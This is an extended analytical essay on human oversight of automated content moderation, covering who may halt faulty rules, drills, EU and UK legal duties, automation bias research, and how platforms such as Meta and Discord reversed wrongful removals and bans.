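Cloudflare's system filtered web traffic and Google's checked quotas; neither system moderated social media. Their failures were also much easier to see. People notice within minutes when websites stop loading, but if a halt fails on a few moderation servers, posts keep disappearing as they do on any other day. Moderators therefore need explicit confirmation that a halt has worked even more than Cloudflare's engineers did.

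The engineering problems do carry over to moderation, which also depends on settings that spread to many servers, code that rarely runs and staff who have to log in. A closer comparison is the safety filter for Google's Gemini models, which lost capacity on 27 February 2026 after a configuration change. According to Google Cloud (2026), an automated alert reached engineers after 17 minutes. They restored the earlier configuration and added servers, but customers' requests kept failing at an increased rate until service fully recovered 1 hour and 58 minutes after the start, more than an hour and a half after the alert.

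### Who can press the button

A stop control that works quickly is also easy to abuse. An employee could halt a fraud rule just before an accomplice posts a scam, or an intruder could switch off enforcement across the platform. The risk is greatest when the safe state is to publish everything.

Requiring two people for every halt would reduce abuse but make real faults worse. If someone mistakenly halts a rule that normally removes 40 posts an hour, a 15-minute halt delays ten removals. If the same rule malfunctions and removes 1,500 posts an hour, waiting 15 minutes for a colleague's approval allows about 375 removals, nearly all wrongful. Anyone on call should therefore be able to halt a single rule alone.

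Halting all enforcement is different because every hour of it creates 19 hours of work for the reviewers. One person could start the halt as a temporary hold, and a second could have 15 minutes to confirm it. After 15 minutes, about 1,040 posts would be waiting. Clearing them would take nearly five hours of spare review time, which is tolerable for a false alarm. If nobody confirms the halt, enforcement resumes, and the first person can still halt individual rules.

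Some evidence supports involving a second person. Joyner and colleagues report that in Google's internal analysis of its outages from 2015 to 2018, a meaningful minority each came from one person's action that had bypassed any safety check. But a second person helps only if someone can reach them. In a Google exercise that simulated an earthquake near its headquarters, staff elsewhere switched to a backup of the system that tracks internal approvals. The backup was useless because everyone who could approve anything or appoint other approvers was at headquarters. A platform should choose approvers in at least two places and time zones.

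Restarting should always take two people, because the person who has spent hours on the repair is badly placed to judge whether it works. The halt has already stopped the harm from the fault, so a few more minutes rarely matter much, but restarting too early repeats that harm. The second person should check that the repaired rule performs well on recent posts and that no old decisions remain in the queue. The platform can then restart the rule in stages, which also avoids the rush that delayed Google's recovery.

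Google recommends limiting emergency access that bypasses normal checks to very few people and monitoring every use. Teams at Google often review the past week's uses together, because colleagues know the work well enough to spot a suspicious pattern, such as someone repeatedly opening a system they don't need. Frequent use may also mean that staff lack a safer everyday tool. The same review would suit a stop control, as long as nobody gets into trouble for an honest false alarm, because fear of blame would make people wait too long to use it.

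### Practising a halt

During a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, Google's engineers tried to relieve the system by shedding some of its load. According to Walcer and colleagues, this caused further failures instead of fixing the outage. They conclude that staff should fully test recovery methods before an emergency, to confirm that the methods work and to learn how to use them.

Google has run company-wide disaster exercises called DiRT since 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* explains that the organisers break live systems and keep experts and managers from taking part, so that everyone else has to cope without them. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the call had room for only 40. During a simulated earthquake, a data-centre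 outage made the login systems fail in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of their workstations.

Exercises on live systems are risky, and some of Google's have caused outages and lost revenue. The organisers therefore require a review and a plan for reversing each test, and staff in a command centre monitor all tests in progress. These plans can still fail. In one test described in *Emergency Response*, Google blocked access to one of a hundred databases, and many important services unexpectedly broke. Engineers tried to reverse the change but couldn't, because they had never tested the reversal. They restored access by another method, which took up to an hour.

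Moderation has the advantage that staff can practise on a very small scale. Four tests would cover most of what can go wrong on the invented platform:

- Every week, staff halt 1% of automated removals for ten minutes. This holds about seven posts.
- Every month, they halt all removals for one minute, except those of known child abuse material. This holds about 70 posts, which take about 20 minutes of the reviewers' spare capacity.
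- Without warning the people on call, an engineer plants an error, such as a faulty rule that affects only posts by test accounts. This tests the whole chain from the alarm to the halt.
- Staff then reverse the planted rule's removals against the clock and check that the posts, the accounts and their strikes are back to normal.

A drill is useful only if people can fail it. These pass marks are proposals for the invented platform, and a platform with more posts or slower servers would need different ones.

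| What staff measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time to halt | No removal under a halted rule later than 60 seconds after the command |
| Actions that slip through | At most 70 in a full halt, with all of them on a list for review |
| Completeness | All 500 servers confirm the halt, and none removes a planted post |
| Scope | All 500 servers still remove a second planted post under a rule that should be running |
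| Access | With the usual login switched off, someone on call sends the command within 5 minutes |
| Reversal | Staff undo all 500 planted removals and their strikes within an hour |

The second mark allows up to 70 removals after the stop, which is the normal number for one minute. This is generous, since only about three would happen if every server fetched the new setting on time, but it leaves room for slow or disconnected servers. During a runaway fault, the count could be much higher even with a quick stop, so staff should set this limit separately for each rule, based on its hourly cap.

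Completeness is the hardest to measure, because a lack of removals proves little when a rule removes few posts. A rule that removes 40 posts an hour at irregular intervals goes about half of all minutes without a removal even while it is running. Staff can get an answer faster by planting posts, but they have to send one to each server. With 500 servers, that takes 500 posts. If staff distributed the posts at random, they would need about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of reaching one particular faulty server.

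These tests also have to cover every type of action. Cloudflare's kill switch had worked many times, but it had never been used on an "execute" rule. If the invented platform has 40 rules and can remove, demote, label or suspend under each of them, there are up to 160 combinations. That is too many to test by hand, but software can test them all every night with planted posts and test accounts, and report any that don't stop.

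## Naming who may intervene and equipping them to do it

Nightly automated tests of the stop control don't show that anybody will use it in time. If a rule breaks at three in the morning, someone has to notice and know that the decision to halt it is theirs. A platform can settle who decides by listing names, but making sure that those people can do the job is harder. Research on how people supervise automation suggests that many of them will struggle.

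### The roles

Suppose the fraud rule on the invented platform starts removing charity appeals again. A reviewer, who judges individual posts and can restore them, will probably see the problem first. The on-call engineer, who carries the emergency phone for that shift, can halt the rule and look for the change that broke it. The policy owner, who is responsible for the content of the rule, decides whether a charity appeal with a payment link should count as fraud. If the problem spreads to other rules or drags on, an incident lead takes charge of the response. The accountable executive answers to the board and regulators for how the platform handles emergencies, and decides on any action that would leave users unprotected for hours.

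In a small company one person may hold several of these roles, but some combinations create conflicting duties. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a hiring manager who must also check a recruitment system for unfairness. If the only remedy is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper, the manager's two jobs conflict. A policy owner whose targets depend on catching fraud has a similar reason to leave a doubtful fraud rule running, so someone else should be able to halt it.

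Dividing one role between two people can leave neither feeling responsible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a template for documenting who oversees an AI system and how. When the researchers applied it to a hiring system, they found two people formally responsible for oversight and identified this risk. An emergency therefore needs one incident lead at a time, and a handover should take effect only once the next lead has confirmed it.

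The five roles don't include assurance, which means an independent check that the arrangements work. Assurance is one of four responsibilities that developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models have to assign under an EU code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses all four, and the others are risk oversight, risk ownership, and support and monitoring. The code doesn't cover platforms' moderation, but the list is useful for finding gaps. On the invented platform, the executive would oversee the risks, the policy owner and the incident lead would own them, and the engineers would provide support and monitoring. To provide assurance, someone outside the moderation department, such as an internal auditor, should review the halts and drills.

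### Who may override, pause, stop and restart

The limits in this matrix are proposals for the invented platform.

| Action | Who may order it | Deputy | Time limit | Who may reverse it or restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override one decision | Any trained reviewer | Shift supervisor | One day, or one hour if the post concerns an event that day | A different reviewer |
| Halt one rule | Any reviewer or engineer on duty | None needed | The on-call engineer looks within 15 minutes, or the incident lead gets the call | The on-call engineer and one other person who knows the rule |
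| Change a threshold | Policy owner | A second owner for the same rule | 30 minutes during an incident, after which the incident lead decides | Policy owner and an engineer |
| Pause a language or region | Incident lead | On-call engineer | The engineer decides if the lead hasn't answered within 10 minutes | Incident lead and a reviewer who reads the language |
| Halt all enforcement | On-call engineer or incident lead | Second on-call engineer | A second person confirms within 15 minutes; the executive decides within 2 hours whether it continues | Incident lead and an engineer who didn't make the repair |

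The executive has to decide within two hours because if a full halt lasted more than about two and a half hours, held posts would wait more than 24 hours on average. The matrix excludes matching against known child abuse material, since only a specialist team should be able to intervene in it.

Naming deputies makes it much more likely that someone will answer an urgent call. Suppose each person on the list answers within five minutes nine times out of ten. With no deputy, one call in ten goes unanswered. With one deputy it is one in a hundred, and with two it is one in a thousand, though trying all three people can take up to 15 minutes. During the faulty update considered earlier, a 15-minute delay would cause about 280 extra wrongful removals. These odds also hold only if people miss calls for unrelated reasons. A public holiday or a telephone outage can make all three unreachable, much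 as Google's simulated earthquake cut off everyone who could approve anything.

Round-the-clock cover also takes more people than managers may expect. Keeping an incident lead and a deputy on call every hour of the week requires 336 hours of duty. If nobody is on call for more than 56 hours a week, the platform needs six trained leads, and probably eight to allow for holidays and illness.

### Central authority or a stop for anyone on duty

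The matrix lets any reviewer halt a single rule, which many managers would resist. If only the incident lead could order halts, one person would know about every change, and engineers could diagnose the fault without colleagues changing other settings at the same time. A scammer would also have fewer people to bribe.

The drawback is delay, since the people who see the errors have to persuade somebody who hasn't. Toyota has long addressed this problem on its assembly lines by letting any worker pull a cord to report a defect. The line stops if the team leader can't fix the problem before the car leaves that work station.

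Suppose each of the invented platform's 120 reviewers mistakenly halts one rule a year, which makes one false halt about every three days. If the platform has 40 rules, the average rule removes about 104 posts an hour, so a 15-minute halt holds 26 posts. The year's false halts would hold about 3,100 posts, and reviewing them would take some 14 hours of the reviewers' spare capacity. A runaway rule that removes 1,500 posts an hour would remove 3,000 while staff waited two hours for permission to stop it. On these figures, letting anyone stop a rule is worth it if it prevents one such wait a year.

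The result depends on how many posts the rule removes. If all 120 false halts affected a spam rule that removes 2,000 posts an hour, they would use up more than eleven days of spare capacity. For the few largest rules, a reviewer's button could page the on-call engineer instead of halting the rule.

A halt of a single rule should stay in force if nobody responds within 15 minutes. It adds about 104 posts an hour to a queue that can absorb 217, so the platform can wait for the next person on the list. A full halt adds 4,170 an hour, so it lapses unless a second person confirms it.

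Reviewers are numerous and often work for outside contractors, so some limits are sensible. Each reviewer might have only one halt open at a time. Reviewers could stop a rule, language or region quickly on their own, but restarting it would always involve someone who can see the whole system.

### What the law requires

No law prescribes such a matrix for content moderation. Several texts cover parts of it, with very different force.

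| Text | What it asks for | Force for a platform's moderation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Binding from December 2027, but probably not for ordinary moderation |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | The same |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff supervise decisions on appeals, and software doesn't make them alone | Binding now, except for small companies |
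| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Protection from purely automated decisions with serious effects | Binding now, if the effect on the person is serious enough |
| Ofcom's codes of practice | A named person accountable for illegal-content and complaints duties | A recommended way to meet binding duties |
| US AI Risk Management Framework, Manage 2.4 | Assigned responsibility for switching off AI that doesn't perform as intended | Voluntary |

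The AI Act sets the most detailed requirements. The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the overseers of a high-risk system can monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". They must remain aware that people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to choose suitable overseers, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

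In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't plan for another extension. A private company's system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

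The EU AI Act's high-risk rules probably don't cover most moderation systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list in Annex III is exhaustive, and content moderation is not among its eight areas. A system can still be classed as high-risk because of a particular listed use, such as influencing elections, though the draft excludes general recommender systems that happen to include political posts. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of democracy organisations, asks the Commission to clarify the guidelines by addressing moderation and recommender systems that a company has specifically tuned to suppress or amplify electoral content. The network expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

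Employment is another listed area. The Commission's draft gives the example of a tutoring platform whose software suspends teachers with low ratings, which in effect ends their work there. The example probably doesn't cover people like Camille Hanson, whose English-teaching business depended on accounts that Meta flagged for deletion, because she did not teach for Meta. But the same area includes AI that monitors or rates workers' performance, so AI that scores moderators could be high-risk even if the platform's moderation software is not.

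For now the Digital Services Act matters more. Article 20(6) covers appeals against removals, demotions and suspensions, but platforms may still automate the original decision. The article also doesn't specify how much the supervising staff must do. Under a lenient reading, a reviewer might comply by confirming a hundred draft rejections with one click, though that would hardly count as supervision.

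Article 22 of the GDPR is broader in one respect, because it can apply to the first decision as well as the appeal. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Removing one holiday photo is unlikely to have a significant enough effect, but suspending an account that provides somebody's income might.

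Ofcom's codes apply under Britain's Online Safety Act. A company that follows them counts as complying with the duties they cover, and one that chooses another method has to be able to show that it meets those duties. The American framework, published in 2023 by the standards agency NIST, is the closest to the matrix. Under Manage 2.4, organisations assign responsibilities for superseding, disengaging or deactivating an AI system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, and make sure that people understand those responsibilities. (Courts can go further in single cases, as Brazil's electoral court did when it ordered human review for two campaigns.)

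Of all these texts, Article 26 sets the fullest standard for overseers, who need competence, training and support as well as authority. Companies often assume that an organisational chart satisfies the article, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. A chart shows who has authority but gives little evidence of their competence, training or support.

### What the person needs

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. The person must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be capable of deciding and acting on the decision, and want to do the job properly. The first three are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility, so they determine whether someone can fairly be blamed for a failure. Gaube and colleagues turn the four conditions into more practical ones that a platform can check for each person named in the matrix.

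To know enough to intervene, a person must first receive the right information. A reviewer who handles an appeal needs the post, the surrounding conversation and the user's explanation. An incident lead needs the error count for each rule and a list of recent changes. The information also has to be noticeable, and the person has to interpret it correctly. If a dashboard showed 160 flashing numbers, the lead would probably miss the one that matters.

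Power means that the intervention works. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the person influence. A stop button that doesn't work is an obvious example, but pseudo-options in a moderation system can be subtler. If a reviewer restores a picture and the matching bank removes it again an hour later, the reviewer never had the power to override the decision.

In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to its crash than those who had a choice. The finding is about how people felt rather than how well they performed, but it suggests that a powerless overseer may stop seeing the outcome as their concern.

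Skill includes knowing the subject as well as the software. A reviewer who doesn't read Portuguese can't judge whether a rule for Portuguese content is working, however well they know the controls.

Willingness to intervene is easy to damage. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can make people more careful, but can also discourage them from overriding the software if every override requires a written report. A platform could avoid this by asking for a short explanation of a random sample of decisions, including those where the reviewer agreed with the software. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing oversight jobs, suggests that people are more likely to want to do the job well if it is motivating and satisfying.

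A task is feasible if someone could do it under the actual conditions. The invented platform expects each reviewer to make 250 decisions a day, which leaves less than two minutes per decision in an eight-hour day. That may be enough time to judge spam, but it is not enough to read the history of a suspended account.

The conditions are easier to state than to measure. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" knowledge vague because the amount needed varies by task. Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it revealed gaps and unclear responsibilities. This suggests that the template is useful for planning, but they didn't measure whether it reduces harm.

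### How badly people supervise automation

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%.

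If moderators behave similarly, automation bias would hide moderate faults from the invented platform's best alarm, though not the largest ones. In a normal hour, careful reviewers find about 6 wrongful removals in the sample of 200. Reviewers who defer to the software and recognise only 45% of its mistakes would find 2.7. If the error rate doubled, they would find 5.4, which is still fewer than careful reviewers find in a normal hour and far below the limit of 14 that triggers the automatic stop. If the error rate rose to 30%, they would find about 27, enough to trigger the stop.

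Fixing this problem takes little extra work. Reviewers already need to sample posts that the software left up, so the platform can mix these with those it removed and hide the software's decisions so that reviewers can't defer to them.

Other evidence suggests that adding a person often does not improve decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. If Meta's language models really make fewer errors than its reviewers, having a person check every decision could make the results worse.

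That is a good reason not to use scarce reviewers to confirm routine removals. It is a weaker objection to a stop control, because the incident lead acts on a count of the software's errors rather than judging individual posts.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. They say supervision becomes a series of approvals, and the supervisors gradually lose the skills they need to judge what they approve.

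They also describe a feedback loop. Companies often train AI on people's approvals, so a tired person who approves a bad result teaches the system to produce more like it. Moderation has the same weakness wherever classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions. If a reviewer confirms a wrongful removal because the software suggested it, the mistake becomes training data.

Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers and office workers who use AI. A moderator who judges one post at a time has a simpler task than someone who approves an agent's plan. But moderators could plausibly lose practice too. If software takes over nearly all ordinary decisions, the remaining reviewers will see mostly strange cases, and during a halt they will suddenly have to handle thousands of ordinary ones.

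### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that many rely on human oversight, although there is little evidence that people can provide it. Requiring oversight may do harm, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable. An organisation can point to the person overseeing it, and that person takes the blame for errors they had no realistic chance of catching. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green would have organisations produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

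The objection applies to appeals. On the invented platform, users appeal only about 300 of the 3,000 wrongful removals a day, so even perfect reviewers would leave 90% of the errors in place. Reviewers who deferred to the software as much as the experienced radiologists did would correct about 135. Human appeals therefore do little to justify using a classifier that makes this many mistakes.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, operators did catch automated systems' errors, and researchers now know more about what helps. This is fair, but Green could accept that oversight sometimes works and still ask for proof in each case.

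A better reply is to rely less on constant attention. An automatic stop triggered by an error count isn't affected by fatigue, and an on-call engineer who responds to an alarm doesn't have to watch a screen all night. People still make the judgements behind the count, so the platform has to know how good those judgements are. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable here, and a moderation team can meet it more easily than most organisations because it makes thousands of similar decisions a day.

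### Measuring and supporting the reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to keep overseers alert, such as planting known errors in the work to see whether people catch them. On the invented platform, each reviewer might receive five planted cases a day among their 250. Experienced colleagues would agree on the right answers beforehand, and the cases would have to look like ordinary work. The planted cases would take up 600 decisions a day, or about 12% of the staff's spare capacity.

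The results are much more informative about the team than about one person on a single day. A good reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors will still miss at least one on two days in five. Across the whole staff, a fall from 90% to 80% would mean 480 catches instead of 540, which is unlikely to be chance. Managers could respond with shorter sessions or more training, but they would need about a month of cases before drawing any conclusion about an individual.

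Reviewers who decide faster and faster while agreeing with the software just as often may have stopped reading, though they may also have become more skilled. Cases with planted errors help to distinguish the two, because a skilled reviewer still catches the errors.

Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may work towards the measure instead of its purpose. A reviewer who fears the planted cases might reverse every doubtful removal. The planted set should therefore include correct removals, and the results shouldn't affect pay. If an AI system does the scoring, the AI Act's high-risk rules may also apply from December 2027. The Commission's draft exempts some systems that support workers in their tasks and report only to those workers.

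Rotating reviewers between tasks addresses boredom and the loss of skill. Reviewers could spend part of each day on appeals, part on the random sample and part on borderline posts with the software's score hidden. The unaided reviews add little work, because reviewers would have to decide those posts anyway. Where the score is useful, the platform can ask reviewers to record their own opinion before they see it, so the score is less likely to influence them. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforcing breaks and removing targets that reward people for the number of cases they process.

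These measures are largely proposals, and some may not work. According to Sterz and colleagues, training and confidence scores have had inconsistent effects in experiments, and people tend to dislike systems that force them to think before they see the answer. The platform can test the effect of showing the software's score by hiding it from half of its reviewers for a month. If each reviewer gets five planted cases a day, each group of 60 would judge about 6,000 in 20 working days, enough to detect a difference of a few percentage points in the share of errors they catch.

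## Stopping a faulty enforcement system and undoing its decisions

Halting a faulty rule prevents new mistakes but does not restore the posts already removed or the accounts already suspended. Reversing those decisions takes longer than halting the rule, and it is easy to leave the work half finished, as Discord and Meta have both done.

### Nine steps in order

| Step | What to decide | Usual mistake |
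|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare the incident | Whether the signs justify an emergency response | Waiting until somebody knows the cause |
| 2. Stop new harm | Which functions to halt | Halting removals while strikes and suspensions continue |
| 3. Preserve the evidence | What to copy before anyone changes it | Rolling back first and overwriting the faulty settings |
| 4. Find everyone affected | Which rule, version and hours to search | Counting only the people who appealed |
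| 5. Reverse the decisions | Whether to do it in bulk or one by one | Assuming that the reversal worked |
| 6. Remove knock-on effects | How far to trace the consequences | Restoring a post but leaving the strike |
| 7. Tell users | What to say while the cause is uncertain | Announcing a cause or a full recovery too early |
| 8. Restart in stages | Which tests the repair must pass | Treating a quiet hour during the halt as proof of the repair |
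| 9. Review | Which safeguards failed and who will fix each one | Stopping at the first bug |

Declaring an incident puts the incident lead in charge and lets staff drop other work. A false alarm takes an hour of a few people's time. Waiting for a diagnosis can take far longer. Facebook engineers looked for the cause of the ranking fault for about five months.

The halt has to include every process that acts on the faulty decisions, such as strike counting and the timer that permanently deletes hidden posts after 30 days.

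A halt leaves the faulty version in place, so engineers can copy it before they roll anything back. They need copies of the model, the thresholds, the bank entries and the list of decisions with their scores. Without these, they may not be able to tell which removals the fault caused.

### Finding the people who never complained

Suppose the faulty update makes 30% of the invented platform's removals wrongful, and staff stop the software after six and a half hours. By then it has removed about 27,100 posts, about 8,125 of them wrongly. If users appeal one in ten of the wrongful removals, a platform that waits for appeals will learn of about 810 and leave the other 7,300 or so posts down.

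Waiting for complaints also favours people with contacts or money. NZ Herald's *NZ users hit by Facebook and Instagram's wrongful bans* describes a make-up artist who tried to appeal after Meta suspended her Instagram account. She got chatbots, automated replies and two calls from call-centre staff who said they could do nothing. Meta restored the account within hours of an inquiry by the broadcaster RNZ. A restaurant owner in the same report paid thousands of dollars to a marketing company in Dubai, which eventually got his account back. A platform that discovers such a mistake should search for every other account suspended under the same version of the rule.

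The search should also cover harmful posts that the system failed to remove. The faulty update did not change the number of removals, so each additional wrongful removal meant one fewer correct removal, and about 7,300 violating posts stayed up. The old version of the classifier can find most of them by rescoring the 2.7 million posts that users published during the fault.

### Reversing in bulk or one by one

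Reviewers who can make 5,200 extra decisions a day would need more than five days to check all 27,100 removals. Restoring everything at once would be quick, but it would also bring back about 19,000 violating posts.

The old version can also help here. Suppose it would have left up 8,000 of the 27,100 posts, and 7,300 of those 8,000 are innocent. If the platform restores the 8,000 immediately, it also restores 700 violating posts. By the earlier formula for choosing a safe state, this does less harm than leaving the 8,000 down, unless a violating post does more than ten times as much harm as a wrongful removal. Reviewers can then check the restored posts in about a day and a half, starting with those getting the most views. About 800 innocent posts remain down because the old version misjudges them too, and only appeals or routine sampling will find those.

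Bulk restoration is appropriate when a fault has removed mostly harmless posts. It would be reckless to restore suspected child abuse material this way, because a specialist has to review each case.

After the reversal, software should check that other people can see every post on the list and that the owner of every listed account can log in and publish.

### Strikes, linked accounts and training data

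A wrongful removal can affect an account long after the post is restored. If the removal led to the account's third strike, the platform may have suspended the account, hidden its other posts and cancelled its advertisements. Subtracting the strike doesn't automatically reverse these penalties. It is safer to recalculate the penalties from the account's whole history, leaving out the wrongful decision, and lift any that are no longer justified.

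Penalties can also spread to other accounts. ABC15's *Mesa business loses access to all social media accounts after wrongful suspension* reports that Meta flagged one personal account belonging to a co-owner of an Arizona rose garden for child sexual exploitation. Meta then suspended every connected account, along with the family's groups and pages. It rejected the appeal within minutes, and the business lost much of its revenue in the middle of the planting season. Restoring only the flagged account would have left the business offline.

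The fault's effect on training data is less visible. If the invented platform trains its classifiers on each day's removals, the fault raises the share of false examples in that day's data from 3% to about 10%. Many of these look like confirmed violations because nobody appealed. A repaired classifier that learns from them may repeat the same mistakes, so engineers have to correct or delete the labels before the next training run.

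Lost reach is the hardest to repair. The platform can remove any penalty that still lowers the account's ranking, and it can let the author republish a restored post with a new date. Neither helps if the post advertised an event that is over.

### One wrong entry in a matching bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of officers beating a person on the ground. A reviewer at Meta mistakenly added the same cartoon to a matching bank for criminal organisations. In January 2022, Meta's software matched the user's post to the bank and removed it.

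According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 (98%). The user whose case reached the Board lost their appeal because Meta upheld the removal under a different rule. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank, where it kept matching other copies.

Meta had safeguards against this. Two reviewers normally had to agree before an image entered this type of bank, and engineers received an alert about the successful appeals around the time Meta removed the user's post. A month later, the cartoon was still in the bank. Meta took it out only after the Board chose the case, and then also reversed the remaining removals and the strikes and restrictions they had caused.

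Meta told the Board how many posts the entry had removed but did not let the Board publish the number. If one in ten users appealed, as on the invented platform, the total removed would be over 2,000, but the real appeal rate may be quite different.

When reviewers reverse a removal, the platform also has to act on the bank entry that caused it, or the entry will keep removing innocent posts. Suppose a wrong entry on the invented platform removes 300 innocent posts a day, 30 of the affected users appeal each day, and reviewers uphold 98% of the appeals. After 30 days the entry has removed 9,000 posts, and about 8,100 of them are still down, even though reviewers have decided nearly every appeal correctly. If five successful appeals were enough to pause the entry, and each appeal took two days, the platform would pause it after about 650 removals.

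Meta's reply, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes a similar mechanism, an "appeals circuit breaker". It pauses a cluster of matching content after a small number of successful appeals, if these are a reasonable share of all appeals, so that staff can review the content again. Staff also move innocent pictures to an "ignore" bank, which prevents future removals. In its June 2023 update, Meta expected more teams to adopt the circuit breaker, but not every bank had it. For some established banks, staff flagged entries with many appeals within 48 hours for possible re-review. Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that the figures would mislead because later steps can correct a bank's mistakes. In the cartoon case, however, those steps restored the posts of people who appealed and left the bank unchanged.

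Staff should take the entry out of the bank before they restore the posts. Some banks scan posts that are already on the platform, so the software may otherwise remove the restored posts again.

### The Discord bans

From May to July 2026, the chat service Discord banned more than 8,000 accounts for posting harmless images. The company publicly admitted this on 7 July, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026).

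Discord compares images with known harmful material. It did not explain exactly how the false matches arose, but PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes a common way to compare images. Software turns an image grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and creates a code that records how bright each square is compared with its neighbours. Two different pictures can therefore get similar codes if their light and dark areas fall in the same places. This could be why chessboards and item screens from the game Minecraft matched harmful material.

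Discord had planned for false matches. A match was supposed to pause the account's uploads until an employee had looked at the image, but a bug banned the account instead. The same bug kept the bans in place after employees cleared the accounts, according to the statement quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*.

The statement counts about 8,200 banned accounts up to the last week before the admission and 200 more over the following weekend. Discord's technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, put the figures at roughly 8,000 and 200. He said that only the last 200 bans involved grid-like images and that the earlier ones involved other harmless pictures, so headlines that blamed grids for all the bans were wrong.

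Some accounts of the case, including the OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, say the flagged images bypassed human review. Discord says an employee always reviews flagged content before the company acts, but its description of the bug contradicts this, because the ban came before the review. Employees apparently did review the images and reach the right answer, but their decision had no effect. This is arguably worse than a missing review, because everyone involved had reason to think the safeguard was working.

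Discord banned an average of about 128 innocent accounts a day until 3 July if the bug began on 1 May, or about 241 a day if it began on 31 May. The final weekend, with 200 bans in two days, was no worse than usual. An alarm for sudden increases would probably not have gone off. The 8,400 banned accounts were also only about 0.004% of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users. People probably noticed the problem with grids because a ban for posting a chessboard is so obviously absurd.

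Checks from three steps of the procedure would have exposed the faults much sooner:

- The false matches belong to step 4. When an employee clears an image, the platform should add it to a list of harmless images and look for others that match the same entry. A cluster of cleared pictures would point to a bad entry or a loose matching limit.
- The ban in place of a pause belongs to step 2, where staff confirm what the system is actually doing to accounts. A test account with a planted match would have shown on the first day that it was banned.
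- The bans that stayed in place belong to step 5. A search for accounts that employees have cleared but that are still banned should find none. At Discord it would have found over a hundred a day.

Nobody at Discord had declared an incident, though, so a procedure that begins with a declaration would not have started. The third check takes few enough resources to run every night, even when nothing seems wrong.

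Discord announced on 7 July that it had unbanned everyone affected by the bug. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* reports that users attached a note disputing this to the announcement on X. Discord asked anyone with remaining problems to reply to the post, which is little use to people without an X account. Emailing every affected user would have been better.

### A fast reversal that came too late

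Meta's software suspended the No Kings coalition's Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m. New York time on 17 October 2026. The coalition held nearly 3,000 events that day, ahead of the US midterm elections.

The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension* reports that the page was back after about 90 minutes, but its administrators regained full access only at 5:33 p.m., about two and a half hours later. Checking only whether the page was visible would have missed that the organisers still lacked full access.

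Ninety minutes is extremely fast for an appeal, but the coalition needed the account that afternoon to reach people who were on their way to events or deciding whether to vote early. A platform should therefore judge the speed of a reversal by how long the content or account stays useful, since an average of 90 minutes would be excellent for holiday photos but poor for a live event.

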